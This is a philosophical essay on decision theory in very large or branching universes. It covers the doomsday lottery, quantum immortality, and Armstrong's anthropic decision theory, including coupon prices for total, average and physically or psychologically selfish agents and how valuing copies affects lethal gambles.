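An unselfish agent might want humanity to exist without caring on which planet or in which branch. In a big world her goal is already met, because humans live on other planets and in other branches whatever happens here. Buying the doomsday ticket doesn't change that, so she has no reason to refuse it, and even a small prize could be enough to make her buy it.

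Few people care about humanity in only this way. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin ask whether we should worry less about nuclear war or asteroids if infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours exist elsewhere. They say it depends on why we were worried. A father who runs to comfort his crying daughter cares about her in particular, and duplicates of her in remote regions don't make his action any less important. An environmentalist may treasure a herd because she believes it is the last of its species. In an infinite universe it isn't, so her concern, taken literally, rests on a false belief. Someone who feared that our extinction would leave the universe without anything like the human race has made the same mistake.

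In the comments on *Shock Level 5*, a forum post about very large universes, one reader complained that a big world takes much of the "oomph" out of preventing extinction, because saving all of humanity is a better motive than slightly reducing the share of humanities that perish. Another answered that the expected number of lives saved is the same. The first reader replied that saving the last fifty pandas seems worth far more than saving fifty when there are 100,000, and that saving the last eight billion humans likewise seems more important than saving eight billion out of infinity.

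The panda example combines the value of individual animals' lives with the value of having pandas at all. Fifty animals' lives are at stake in both cases, but the survival of the species is at stake only in the first. The value of the lives grows with their number, while the value of having pandas at all stops growing once there are enough to keep the species going. A big world removes only the concern for the species' survival, and the reader conceded that concern for humans is more like concern for the individual animals, because we care about people more for their own sake.

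The next reply was updateless: the same decision procedure runs in infinitely many worlds, so you are choosing for all of them rather than for one planet, and you save eight billion people in each. The first reader objected that other humans will be safe regardless of how many worlds the decision covers. The reader added that every individual also exists in infinitely many places, so the decision doesn't save anyone's life in the sense of determining whether they exist. It only increases the measure of those lives, which the reader found "sort of hard to get excited about".

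The updateless reply does answer a different worry, that nothing we do in a big world makes any difference. Knutzen argues in *Every History* that in an infinite universe your choices can't alter the overall pattern of events. Suppose your duplicates help a woman called Ayumi, or her duplicates, two thirds of the time. According to Knutzen, the laws of physics explain that ratio, and your decision to help only settles which kind of history you are in. An updateless agent can agree that the laws fix the ratio and add that they do so through the duplicates' reasoning, which is the same as the agent's. If that reasoning favoured helping more strongly, the ratio would be higher. Knobe and colleagues remark in a footnote that a novelist who decides to work tonight should expect most of his counterparts to do the same, but they set this aside by assuming a causal decision theory.

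A policy can change how much of the world goes well. But the agent who wants humanity to exist somewhere doesn't care how much, so this gives her no reason to refuse the doomsday ticket.

Knutzen's remedy is to restrict the aim of promoting value to what happens "around here". This restores a reason to protect our own planet, but the preference is no longer impartial, because it can be stated only from a particular standpoint. Total preferences don't need this restriction if the total is finite. *Infinite Ethics* points out that, in a finite world, atrocities on a hundred thousand other planets would not make one on Earth any smaller, because what counts is the absolute difference an act makes. Adding a finite amount to an infinite sum leaves it unchanged, so *Shock Level 5* requires a weighting of the whole multiverse that sums to one, representing how much the agent cares about each part.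 Alternatively, Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that several ways of extending total views to infinite worlds allow us to reason as if only the finite part we can affect existed.

### Impartial, but not proportional

Wanting humanity to exist somewhere is an extreme case of a broader attitude. Let $m$ be the measure of branches in which humanity flourishes, and $g(m)$ the value an impartial agent places on having that measure. With total preferences, $g$ is proportional to $m$. For the agent who wants humanity to exist somewhere, $g$ jumps to its maximum as soon as $m$ is above zero and stays there, and many other attitudes lie between these two.

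Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) takes that middle ground, proposing that very similar experiences add less and less value as they accumulate, with their total value approaching a limit. The motive is a dislike of futures that consist of one excellent life copied endlessly. A follow-up to *The Saturation View* stresses that the theory doesn't treat duplicates as worthless, since a second copy of a blissful life would still add almost as much value as the first. But a big world may contain an enormous number of near-duplicates. Suppose, for illustration, that an amount $x$ of similar experience has value $1 - e^{-x}$. Halving $x$ from 0.2 to 0.1 then removes nearly half the value, while halving it from 20 to 10 removes less than 0.01%. How much a given proportional loss of measure matters therefore depends on how much similar life there is.

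An impartial agent who averages everyone's welfare can go wrong in a different way. If the hundred people in the lottery were the only people anywhere, she would buy the doomsday ticket, because the average over everyone who exists would rise from 10 to 10.02. Adding people the lottery doesn't affect can change her decision. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that when this background population is large enough, average utilitarianism ranks outcomes as an additive theory would. Each life then counts for its welfare minus the background average, so her decision depends on how well off the unaffected people are. If their average is 5, not buying is worth 1,000 − 500 = 500 and the doomsday ticket about 5, so she refuses. If it is 12, not buying is worth 1,000 − 1,200 = −200 and the ticket about −2, so she buys.

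Even people who would never buy the ticket may not add up value consistently. Suppose you live in a simulation, and its operator offers to turn it into a paradise. If you like, the operator will also run a billion copies of the ordinary version, in which you and everyone else live decent lives and die. Anyone who adds up value must want the copies very badly, but many of us would see no great reason to ask for them. If the copies were already running and declining them meant switching them off, declining would look monstrous, although the difference in total value would be almost the same. Many people's horror at the doomsday lottery may therefore come from a conviction that ending lives is wrong rather than from a wish for as much life as possible.

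*For The People Who Are Still Alive* takes roughly this position. Its author doesn't want more copies, but wants the largest possible *proportion* of future selves to be happy. The essay argues that everyone is born somewhere in a big world, so we should put more effort into giving people good lives than into creating them. But killing someone doesn't undo their birth, it adds, and only shortens their average lifespan. One commenter objected that if existing once is all that matters, and everyone exists, no action matters. The commenter suggested replacing the checkmark beside each possible person with a dial showing how fully that person exists. A lethal gamble would turn down many of these dials, even though it wouldn't remove any checkmarks.

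To be ordinarily prudent in a branching world, an agent must value outcomes in proportion to their measure. In a single chancy world, halving your chance of survival is worth it only if the prize at least doubles the value of surviving, taking death as zero. To reach the same answer in a branching world, the agent must give half the measure half the value. If value grew with the square root of measure instead, a prize that raised the value of surviving by about 42 per cent would be enough. Tarsney and Wilkinson list additivity and impartiality as separate assumptions. Without additivity, someone in a big world can treat every person and place alike, yet refuse a lethal gamble when only one outcome will be real and accept the same gamble when all of them will be.

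## What does a selfish agent decide, and which kind of selfishness is meant?

A selfish agent's decisions depend on whom she counts as herself. Two agents can care only about themselves, agree on every probability, and still pay different prices for the same bet, because one would value an exact copy living in her place and the other wouldn't. Stuart Armstrong calculated these prices for a harmless coupon. In a lethal gamble, the same difference can determine whether an agent counts her own death as a loss.

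### Pricing the coupon

A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in separate rooms if it lands tails. Nobody knows how the coin landed or whether anyone else exists. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails, and we can assume welfare is proportional to money. What is the most she should pay?

This is the Sleeping Beauty ticket again, except that nobody is around on Sunday to choose a policy. Armstrong's paper on ADT gets round this with three principles:

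- **Anthropic diachronic consistency.** If an agent's future copies share her preferences, they should decide as she would have wanted them to.
- **Irrelevant outside details.** Facts outside the agents' situation, such as whether they were all copied from one original person, don't change what they should do.
- **Irrelevant inside details.** Agents should decide the same way in any two situations that match in their setup, in the linked decisions open to them and in what each of those decisions is worth to each agent.

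Decisions are *linked* when some combinations of them cannot occur. The two people created on tails are identical, so either both buy or both refuse.

For an agent with total preferences, the first two principles are enough. Imagine an original person who knows that the machine is about to copy her. If every copy buys at a price of £x, one person loses x on heads and two people gain 1 − x on tails. The policy is worth

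$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12 \cdot 2(1-x) = 1 - \tfrac32 x,$$

which is positive for any price below £2/3, or about 67p. An agent who cares about the average welfare of the copies counts the gain on tails once instead of twice. For her the policy is worth

$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12(1-x) = \tfrac12 - x,$$

so she stops at 50p.

The averager's price also depends on who else she includes in the average. If she averages over the copies and Ω other people, the break-even price becomes (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). One other person raises it from 50p to 57p, and a hundred raise it to 66p. Adding people the coupon can't affect makes her behave more like an agent with total preferences, as we would expect from Tarsney and Thomas's result about large background populations.

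Both calculations keep the coin's probability at one half. But the agent who pays 67p bets as if it held SIA's belief about the coin, and the agent who pays 50p bets as if it held SSA's, so Armstrong calls their behaviour SIA-like and SSA-like.

ADT extends this method to agents who aren't identical. A linking is *self-confirming* if believing in it leads the agents to choices that make it true. For example, identical people will choose alike whether they expect to choose alike or differently, because they reason in the same way from the same belief, so only the expectation of choosing alike is self-confirming. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of worlds.

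### One cell apart

On tails, each of the two selfish copies cares only about her own money, so they have no shared goal for an original person to pursue on their behalf. It is also unclear what a selfish agent wants in a world that contains only somebody exactly like her.

To separate the possibilities, Armstrong calls the two people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. They are identical except for their names, and on heads the machine is equally likely to create either. A *physically selfish* Beauty values only the particular individual who is Beauty. A *psychologically selfish* Beauty values only Beauty if both women exist, but if just one exists she values that one, whichever it is. These are the utilities when everyone buys the coupon at £x, with refusal worth zero and the selfish columns written from Beauty's side:

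| World | Probability | Total | Average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected utility | | 1 − 3x/2 | 1/2 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Break-even price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

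The two selfish columns differ in one cell, where the coin lands heads and only Snow White exists. In that case, Snow White has paid for a losing coupon. A psychologically selfish Beauty counts this loss as her own. A physically selfish Beauty does not, so she loses money in only half of the losing cases and can pay more for a coupon.

Armstrong then applies the third principle. The columns for the psychologically selfish agent and the agent with average preferences are identical, so these two must pay the same price. The physically selfish agent's expected utility is half that of the agent with total preferences, and halving all of an agent's utilities doesn't change what she prefers, so these two must also pay the same price. The halving matters, though, if an agent has mixed motives. An agent whose motives are an equal mixture of psychological selfishness and total preferences pays 60p,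 while one who mixes the two kinds of selfishness equally pays 57p.

A causal decision theorist can object that the third principle treats several people's choices as one. Armstrong replies that any agent would want others, including her own future copies, to follow it. The objection affects only the psychologically selfish Beauty, who needs the choices to be linked because Snow White makes the decision in the heads world where Beauty doesn't exist. A physically selfish Beauty gains and loses only through her own coupon, so she reaches 67p without linking the choices.

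### From one selfish price to two

In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), Stuart Armstrong treated selfishness as a single kind of preference and argued that selfish agents pay 50p. The argument used an early version of the third principle, which Armstrong called the axiom of isomorphic decisions. A selfish buyer loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails, and so does an averager, so they should act alike. A reader called Manfred objected that the axiom, as stated, also covered cases with different numbers of people in each world, where it gave the wrong answer. Armstrong then tightened it to require the same worlds with the same number of people in each.

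Three years later, on the same forum, Beluga (2014) challenged the selfish price itself. In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, Beluga argued for 67p by adding a gnome to each room. The gnomes are there before the toss, and each adopts the goals of any person who appears in its room. A person is certain to appear in any given room if the coin lands tails, but has only an even chance of appearing there if it lands heads. So by ordinary Bayesian updating, a gnome who sees a person should give tails a probability of 2/3. It will advise a selfish person to pay up to 67p, and Beluga saw no reason for her to ignore the advice.

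But Beluga noticed that the same gnome would give bad advice to other people. It would tell an averager to pay 67p and an agent with total preferences to pay 80p. A commenter called lackofcheese traced the error to the gnome in the empty room. On heads somebody in the other room still pays for a losing coupon, and an agent with total preferences cares about that loss. A gnome who stops caring when its own room is empty leaves the loss out:

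$$\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac14(-x) + \tfrac12 \cdot 2(1-x) = 1 - \tfrac54 x.$$

The break-even price is then 80p. This price is wrong for everyone except an unusual kind of altruist, who cares about everyone's money but only in worlds where she exists. Someone can therefore add up everyone's welfare and still misprice the coupon by ignoring the worlds where she doesn't exist.

Armstrong suspected that the extra gnome was responsible for the selfish price too. If that gnome hated the person in the other room, for instance, it would enjoy her losses and advise buying at any price below £1. Beluga answered that you should follow the gnome if it shares your goals when you exist and is indifferent to everything when you don't. A selfish person's gnome meets this condition, so the 67p price still holds, provided that a selfish person is indifferent to everything in worlds where she doesn't exist.

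Beluga then argued against this proviso, playing devil's advocate. Suppose you are in the left-hand room. Had the coin landed differently, somebody else might have been there. You share no past with her, and being in the same room doesn't make her you. On this view, a selfish person has no reason to single her out and should go back to paying 50p. Beluga wondered whether both attitudes might be coherent.

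Armstrong accepted this in a reply in October 2014. By then lackofcheese had recast the argument without gnomes, and Armstrong called it solid. But it relied on giving the two possible people different names. If they are strictly identical, a selfish agent can reason that a heads world with her in it isn't really different from one with an exact copy instead. Armstrong remarks that we wouldn't treat a friend differently if we learned that she was a perfect copy and the original had never existed.

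Armstrong concluded that the word "selfish" only partly defines a utility function. It specifies what to value when you have one past and one future, and the agents who pay 67p and 50p agree in all such cases. They disagree only about worlds with copies, which the ordinary meaning of the word doesn't cover. Armstrong compared "selfish" to "featherless biped", a description that identifies humans in familiar cases without explaining what a human is.

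One reader thought this went too far. Suppose two early humans agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds, and then meet a penguin. They may argue about whether it is a bird, but their agreement about the earlier cases doesn't show that the question has no right answer. Similarly, one way of extending "selfish" might be more natural than the other. That is a fair point about the concept, but it wouldn't give an agent with the less natural preferences a reason to change them.

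Neither extension gives a comfortable price when there are many copies. Suppose that heads creates one person out of a million possible people and tails creates all of them. A physically selfish agent would almost certainly not have existed on heads, so she will pay only about a ten-thousandth of a penny less than the full £1. Beluga admits that such an agent will bet at extreme odds on living in a huge universe without empirical evidence, but doesn't find this a strong objection. A psychologically selfish agent still pays 50p. Armstrong's claim that a selfish philosopher would bet at even odds on the size of the universe fits only the psychologically selfish kind.

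### Paying more after learning your name

In the discussion of Armstrong's reply, lackofcheese raised a problem for a selfish agent who averages over everyone he might be. The two possible people here are Jack and Roger. Before Jack knows his name, he averages over his possible selves and will pay 50p. When he learns that he is Jack, he has only one possible self on tails, and the heads world that contained only Roger drops out. That leaves a weight of 1/4 on heads and 1/2 on tails, so he will now pay 67p. He would also pay 67p if he learned that he was Roger, so he knows before learning his name that he will raise his price.

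Somebody could exploit this. Before Jack learns his name, he will accept 55p in return for a promise to pay £1 on tails, since he thinks the promise costs him only 50p. Once he learns it, he thinks the promise costs him 67p and will pay 65p to be released from it, so he loses 10p however the coin landed.

Wei Dai had already put a similar question to Armstrong in 2011, about a ticket that pays £1 on heads. In Dai's version, heads creates one person, always in Room 1, and tails creates one person in each room. A selfish averager would commit in advance to paying up to 67p if told she is in Room 1, because on tails there is an even chance that she is the other copy and won't have to pay. Once she hears that she is in Room 1, she knows that she would bear any loss on tails, so she will pay at most 50p. Armstrong explained that the announcement changes both her information and her utility function.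 If she sticks to her earlier commitment, nobody can profit from the change.

Jack could do the same, but lackofcheese thought this was a poor defence. An updateless hitchhiker pays the driver because a policy of paying gets her out of the desert, but when Jack refuses to go above 50p, nobody gains in any possible world. He would prefer a policy of paying 67p whether he turned out to be Jack or Roger.

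Armstrong's second answer is better. This averager combines two incompatible attitudes. He averages over both people when both exist, which fits a price of 50p, but he ignores any world he is absent from, which fits a price of 67p. No single utility function over worlds does both. A psychologically selfish Beauty doesn't have this problem. She cares about Snow White's loss on heads, and since the two women learn nothing about the coin from their names, she can treat their decisions after learning them as linked. Her price is 50p both before and after she learns her name. As lackofcheese pointed out, the objection was aimed only at the mixed averager, so it doesn't refute either of Armstrong's types. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai asks whether an agent whose selfish values are about to shift should freeze them, which is a separate problem.

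An averager also has to decide whom to average over. Dai imagines pulling 100 people off the street and tossing a coin. We tell 99 of them how it landed and tell the remaining person the opposite. If you hear "heads", a ticket that pays £1 on heads should be worth up to 99p to you. But if you average only over people who heard what you heard, and the ticket costs £x, they gain an average of £(1 − x) on heads and lose an average of £x on tails. You will therefore pay no more than 50p, as if you had heard nothing. In an infinite universe, where somebody makes every possible observation, you would never learn anything from evidence if you averaged this way.

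Armstrong replied that the average should cover all 100 people. Buying then gains 1 − x for 99 of them on heads and loses x for one of them on tails, which restores the price of 99p. This works only because the group stays the same whatever its members go on to observe. That condition fails if the average covers only people who will find themselves alive tomorrow.

### The constant that cancels

The physically selfish column of the table has a zero where only Snow White exists. Any other death constant C could stand there instead. Buying the coupon is then worth

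$$\tfrac14(-x) + \tfrac14 C + \tfrac12(1-x),$$

and refusing it is worth C/4. The constant appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the break-even price at 67p. Beauty could regard her own absence as neutral, as a catastrophe or as nearly as good as being alive, and she would pay exactly the same.

This happens because buying a coupon doesn't change anyone's chance of existing. In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, lackofcheese set the constant to zero for convenience and warned that its value would matter if you could influence the probability of your own existence. lackofcheese repeated the warning in a comment on Armstrong's October reply, and Armstrong agreed. The warning is the most important remark in the exchange for the immortality argument, because a lethal gamble affects whether you exist.

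### When an exact duplicate survives

Suppose an exact duplicate of you lives on a distant planet and your two lives have so far been the same. Each of you is offered a gamble, and because your duplicate reasons exactly as you do, you will both play or both decline. If you both decline, each of you will have a life worth 10. If you both play, a vacuum bubble will destroy one of the two planets at random, without warning, and the survivor will have a life worth 12.

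A physically selfish agent faces the same gamble as in the earlier example, since she doesn't know which planet the bubble will destroy. The duplicate's survival doesn't make up for her own death, so she declines unless her death constant is above 8.

A psychologically selfish agent may see no loss. Whichever planet the bubble destroys, one person exactly like her remains, with a life worth 12. If she values whoever remains, playing is worth 12 and she accepts. Her death constant doesn't enter the calculation because every outcome includes a copy of her.

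Armstrong's definition doesn't quite commit a psychologically selfish Beauty to this. It covers a world in which Snow White existed *instead of* Beauty, whereas here both have lived and one of them dies. If Beauty considers the whole history, both women existed, so by the definition she should value only Beauty. Her death is then a loss to her, just as it is to a physically selfish Beauty. She loses nothing by dying only if she judges the outcome by who is left at the end.

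Armstrong's own example points towards the second reading. Armstrong writes that an agent of this kind would cheerfully use a teleporter that scanned her, built a copy far away and destroyed the original. But the copy replaces her, while nothing replaces the person lost to the bubble, and Mallah treated the two cases differently for that reason. Someone could be happy to travel by teleporter and still object to losing one of two lives already under way.

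Armstrong suggests that a utility function could also give partial credit for similarity, with a result somewhere between the two types. Suppose an agent gives a near-duplicate a fraction s of the concern she has for herself. Her price for the coupon is then 2/(3 + s) pounds, which falls from 67p to 50p as s rises from 0 to 1. In the gamble, with a death constant of zero, playing is worth 6 + 6s, so she accepts only if s is above 2/3. She doesn't have to decide whether a near-duplicate "really" is her, since she can care about it a good deal but less than she cares about herself.

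Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* gives another case in which existing copies are at risk. You and everyone you know live in a simulation, and 100 identical copies of it are running. Money is short, and you must choose between two plans. Under the safe plan, the operators shut down 99 copies and keep one running until the end of the universe. Under the risky plan, they have a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. Dai prefers the safe plan and thinks that most people would.

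One reader offered a simple explanation. *Your* simulation has a 1 per cent chance of surviving under either plan, but the chance that some copy survives is 100 per cent under the safe plan and only 1 per cent under the risky one. If each life is worth 10 and death is worth zero, the preferences compare as follows:

| Preferences | Safe plan | Risky plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, counting your copies only | 10 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | Indifferent |
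| Physically selfish | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | Indifferent |
| Psychologically selfish, valuing whoever remains | 10 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | Safe plan |
| Survivor-only | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |

Of the four agents, only the psychologically selfish one shares Dai's preference. She is easy to confuse with the survivor-only agent, since both play when the bubble destroys one of two planets. But unlike the survivor-only agent, she cares a great deal whether anyone like her is left. Another reader attributed the preference for the safe plan to ordinary caution about risk, but that explains little without a reason why the hundredth copy is worth less than the first.

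Dai uses "identical copy immortality" for the underlying intuition that losing some copies matters little as long as one survives. One commenter defended it by arguing that nobody can notice 99 of 100 copies vanishing. But the same argument would imply that sudden death matters little even to someone with no copies, since they wouldn't notice it either. Dai admits that the intuition doesn't fully extend to quantum branches and that we seem to have no theory of why it shouldn't. A psychologically selfish agent's decision depends heavily on whether she treats all the branches together as one world full of copies or values each branch separately.

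### Why the coupon price doesn't fix the value of death

Now suppose that the same bubble threatens both planets. If you and your duplicate play, there is an even chance that it destroys both planets and an even chance that it destroys neither, and survivors again have lives worth 12. This time a psychologically selfish agent needs a death constant as well, because half of the outcomes contain no copy of her for her to value. Here are both kinds of selfishness with two different constants:

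| Agent | Price of coupon | Bubble destroys one planet | Bubble destroys both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically selfish, C = 0 | 67p | Decline | Decline |
| Physically selfish, C = 9 | 67p | Play | Play |
| Psychologically selfish, C = 0 | 50p | Play | Decline |
| Psychologically selfish, C = 9 | 50p | Play | Play |

The psychologically selfish agents here value whoever remains. An agent who pays 67p for the coupon may accept both gambles or refuse both. An agent who pays 50p may accept or refuse the one that threatens both planets. So you can't predict what an agent will do when her life is at stake just from knowing whether her behaviour is SIA-like or SSA-like. Her coupon price shows how she weighs losses on heads against gains on tails, but buying the coupon never involves a choice between existing and not existing, which is the comparison her death constant measures.

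We also can't infer her beliefs from her bets. In an example from *Against Self-Location* (2024), someone makes five copies of a sleeping person, and each copy bets on which number it has been assigned. If the copies want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1. But if they care more about winnings that go to a heavier body, and the copy numbered 10 is more than twice as heavy as a copy numbered 1, they should all bet on 10, as if they thought 10 was more likely, even though only their goal has changed.

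The same paper considers Boltzmann brains, short-lived observers that form from random fluctuations. People who count only the winnings of those who persist will bet as if they were certain not to be Boltzmann brains. Similarly, a survivor-only agent acts as if she were certain to survive, and her choices alone don't show whether she believes she will survive.

To discover an agent's death constant, you would have to offer her a choice that affects whether she exists.

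## When does caring about "me" bring survival-conditioning back?

Survival-conditioning comes back when an agent values a policy by the average welfare of the selves it leaves alive. Even if she keeps every branch at its original weight, chooses her policy in advance and never treats her survival as evidence, she may accept a lethal gamble, because the average leaves out branches where none of her selves survive. Some people adopt such an average because they think extra copies of themselves add nothing, and others because they care about their next experience, which the dead don't have.

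### Averaging over copies

This derivation is the report's own. Suppose an agent values a world by the average welfare of her copies in it, and assigns the death constant $C$ to a world without any. A gamble leaves her alive in a set of branches $S$ with total measure $M$. Each surviving branch $i$ has measure $m_i$ and contains one copy of her, with welfare $q_i$. As before, $u$ is the survivors' average welfare, weighted by measure.

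If the branches are separate possibilities, only one of them will turn out to be real. Each possible world then contains one copy of her or none. A world with one copy is worth $q_i$, since the average of a single number is that number, and a world with none is worth $C$. Her expected value is

$$\sum_{i \in S} m_i q_i + (1-M)\,C = M u + (1-M)\,C,$$

which is the ordinary formula for a self-regarding agent.

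If all the branches are real, they make up one world, and she takes one average over every copy in it:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S} m_i q_i}{\sum_{j \in S} m_j} = u.$$

$M$ has dropped out. $C$ has too, because there is only one world and it contains copies of her, so she never has to value a world without any. The weights in this average are exactly those that survival-conditioning produces, although she hasn't updated on anything.

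An agent who adds up her copies' welfare, with nonexistence at zero, gets $M u$ in both cases. In the earlier gamble, declining was worth 10 and playing gave 12 in half the measure:

| Rule for copies | Value of playing if one branch is real | Value of playing if all branches are real |
|---|---|---|
| Average, $C = 0$ | 6, so decline | 12, so play |
| Add | 6, so decline | 6, so decline |

The averager, unlike the adder, therefore has to consider whether many-worlds is true. If she gives many-worlds a probability $p$, playing is worth $12p + 6(1-p)$ to her, and she plays if $p$ is above two thirds.

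Averaging over real branches is harmless when nobody's existence is at stake. In the coupon case, where heads creates one copy and tails creates two, Armstrong has the averager take one average for heads and another for tails, and she pays up to 50p. Suppose a quantum coin decides the matter and both results are real. Averaging over everyone who exists then gives

$$\frac{\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12 \cdot 2(1-x)}{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2} = \tfrac23 - x,$$

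so her limit rises to 67p, the same as the adder's. The denominator is 3/2 whether or not the copies buy, so it can't change the order of the policies. In the lethal gamble the denominator is $M$, which is 1 if she declines and ½ if she plays.

### Which copies go into the average?

An averager can accept the physics, on which all the branches are real, without treating them as one world. She can take a separate average in each branch and then weight the averages by measure. This gives $M u + (1-M)\,C$ again, which restores her reason to refuse.

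The 2011 forum post *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* shows how much this choice matters. Its author wanted to maximise the average utility of future copies, and a commenter objected that such a person should buy lottery tickets and want to be dead wherever they lose. The author replied that the average was taken within each universe, so the verdict would depend on the value of universes with no copies in them. This fully answers the objection for the ordinary lottery in the post, where only one result happens. For a quantum lottery, it works only for someone who counts each branch as a separate universe.

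The post bases averaging on the intuition that a hundred copies having exactly the same nice experience amount to one nice experience. That intuition doesn't support averaging when the copies' experiences differ. Counting each distinct life once and adding them up would fit the intuition equally well, and the disappearance of a distinct life would then count as a loss. The commenter thought that dividing by the number of copies had no justification.

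The wish in *For The People Who Are Still Alive* for the largest possible proportion of happy future selves is ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose that declining a gamble leaves 80 per cent of your measure happy and 20 per cent unhappy, while playing leaves half of it happy and the other half dead. Playing is better if the proportion is of the selves who exist afterwards (100 per cent against 80), but worse if it is of the measure you have now (50 per cent against 80). The essay equates its proportion with the probability of a good outcome in an expected-utility calculation, which fits the second reading better.

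A very large universe complicates the averager's position further, because it may contain near-copies of her who never face the gamble. If she counts them as herself, they go into the average too. Let their weight be $W$ and their average welfare $b$. A policy is then worth

$$\frac{M u + W b}{M + W}.$$

When $W$ is very large, this ranks policies by $M(u-b)$, as does the self-regarding formula with a death constant of $b$. The survivor-only rule behaves as if the value of death changed with each policy, but a large background of unaffected copies fixes that value at $b$. In the example, the agent plays if the unaffected copies' lives are worth more than 8 and declines if they are worth less. Exact duplicates don't help fix the value, because they face the same gamble and decide the same way.

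The same arithmetic works for outcomes other than survival. Someone could average over only those successors who win the lottery, and every losing branch would drop out. In the comments on *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, its author can't see why, if the weights of branches were only a matter of what one cares about, caring only about copies who win the lottery wouldn't lead one to expect to win it, and actually to see that happen. An updateless agent can avoid that conclusion by separating her values from her predictions. Her losing successors will see losing tickets, however little she cares about them. But she then needs a reason to exclude the dead from her average that doesn't also let her exclude the losers.

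### Preferences about the next experience

People usually plan by asking what will happen to them next, and they want it to be good. This gives the survivor-only agent a reason to count the branches where she holds a losing ticket but not those where she dies, since a successor with a losing ticket has a disappointing next experience, while a branch in which she dies contains no next experience.

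Turchin describes someone who cares only about what he might feel and so ignores worlds where he feels nothing. Turchin contrasts him with a mother who needs $1,000 for her child's treatment. If she wins the money in only a tenth of the worlds and dies in the rest, her child has neither treatment nor a mother in the worlds where she dies. Turchin calls values like hers "world-caring" and associates them with causal decision theory, and he associates values based only on one's own experience with evidential decision theory. This is a mistake, because both theories take the agent's values as given. An evidential decision theorist can care about her child in worlds where she is dead.

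Preferences about the next experience depend on whether the branches are real, as averaging does. David Wallace objected that if the immortality argument rests on nobody being able to experience oblivion, it should stop us expecting death in a single world too. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* answers that only many-worlds guarantees a survivor somewhere. On Parfit's view of identity, the person's psychological continuity is then unbroken, and the lethal event is just a split that failed to happen. In a single world governed by chance, there may be no next experience, and someone who wants a good one has to decide how bad having none would be. If all the branches are real, she can say that there will certainly be a next experience and ask only how good it will be.

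But "my next experience" assumes that there is exactly one, and a branching world usually contains many. In an online discussion of the doomsday lottery, commenters disagreed about what to do with a preference that rests on this false assumption. One wanted to translate it into a preference that doesn't, arguing that we have mental machinery for predicting our next experience, memories of it working well, and preferences stated in its terms. Nobody has shown that the right translation adds up value over copies. Most people wouldn't accept a much lower standard of living to be copied many times, so something closer to an average may suit them better.

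Another commenter saw no need to translate the old preferences. The same mind could discard them and form new ones from its better picture of the world. You would ask yourself, as if for the first time, how valuable it would be for a certain number of beings like you to exist, with lives of a certain quality. This commenter would answer using empathy and the kind of reasoning we apply to populations, without mentioning a next experience.

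The reply was that a new picture of the world ought to leave ordinary life roughly as it was. Starting afresh suits someone who is already impartial between her own future and other people's, but for anyone else it could change decisions that have nothing to do with branching. Our empathy for a person like us is not much stronger than our empathy for a random human, so someone who cared about her future selves only out of empathy might have to give most of her money to charity.

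A person can revise a preference whatever its origin. The further objection that evolution produced these preferences, so no mind "came up with them" and could be asked to try again, therefore doesn't rule out revising them. Their evolutionary history gives some reason to distrust them in strange cases. Armstrong notes that a sense of personal identity helped our ancestors plan for the long term, but they never met duplication or merging, so we shouldn't expect good intuitions about either. Turchin adds that evolution favours those who leave descendants in the largest share of worlds, which is why most evolved values are world-caring.

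The case for translating is stronger for most people, since few would accept such an upheaval in their ordinary lives. But translating doesn't have to lead to the immortalist's verdict, because "I want my next experience to be good" has at least two translations into a branching world. One is $u$, the average over the next experiences that exist. The other is $M u + (1-M)\,C$, which includes a value $C$ for having no next experience. The two rank the options the same way whenever a choice doesn't affect survival, so ordinary planning can't show which one a person had in mind. If a translation should disturb ordinary decisions as little as possible, the second is better, because people who thought of their lives as a single thread were already anxious to avoid a sudden, painless death.

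People's reluctance to be copied if it means a lower standard of living is also weaker evidence for averaging than it looks. It shows that they put little value on gaining copies, but they may still mind losing measure they already have. Someone who gave no value to measure beyond her present amount, but full weight to any fall below it, would turn down both the copying offer and the lethal gamble.

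### When the gamble can leave an injured survivor

An agent who cares only about her survivors has a reason of her own to fear such gambles. Suppose a lottery ticket wins in one of 2,000,000 equally weighted branches. Wherever it loses, an unintended catastrophe kills the ticket-holder without warning, except that about one time in a million it leaves her alive and badly injured. By the original weights, injury is a remote risk. Among the survivors it is the likeliest outcome:

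| Outcome | Branches | Share of all branches | Share of branches with a survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, unhurt | 1 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1/3 |
| Loses, injured | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2/3 |
| No survivor | 1,999,997 | Nearly all | Discarded |

The forum post that introduced this example mistakenly gives the chance of injury as one in three, which is the chance of winning. Two of the three survivors are injured, so the correct figure is two in three.

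If her present life is worth 10 and an injured one 2, a survivor-only agent accepts only if the prize is worth more than 26, because (26 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3 = 10. The doomsday ticket that looked attractive earlier, with its prize of 12, would now be worth about 5.3 to her, so she would refuse it based on her own values, without considering grieving relatives or lost measure.

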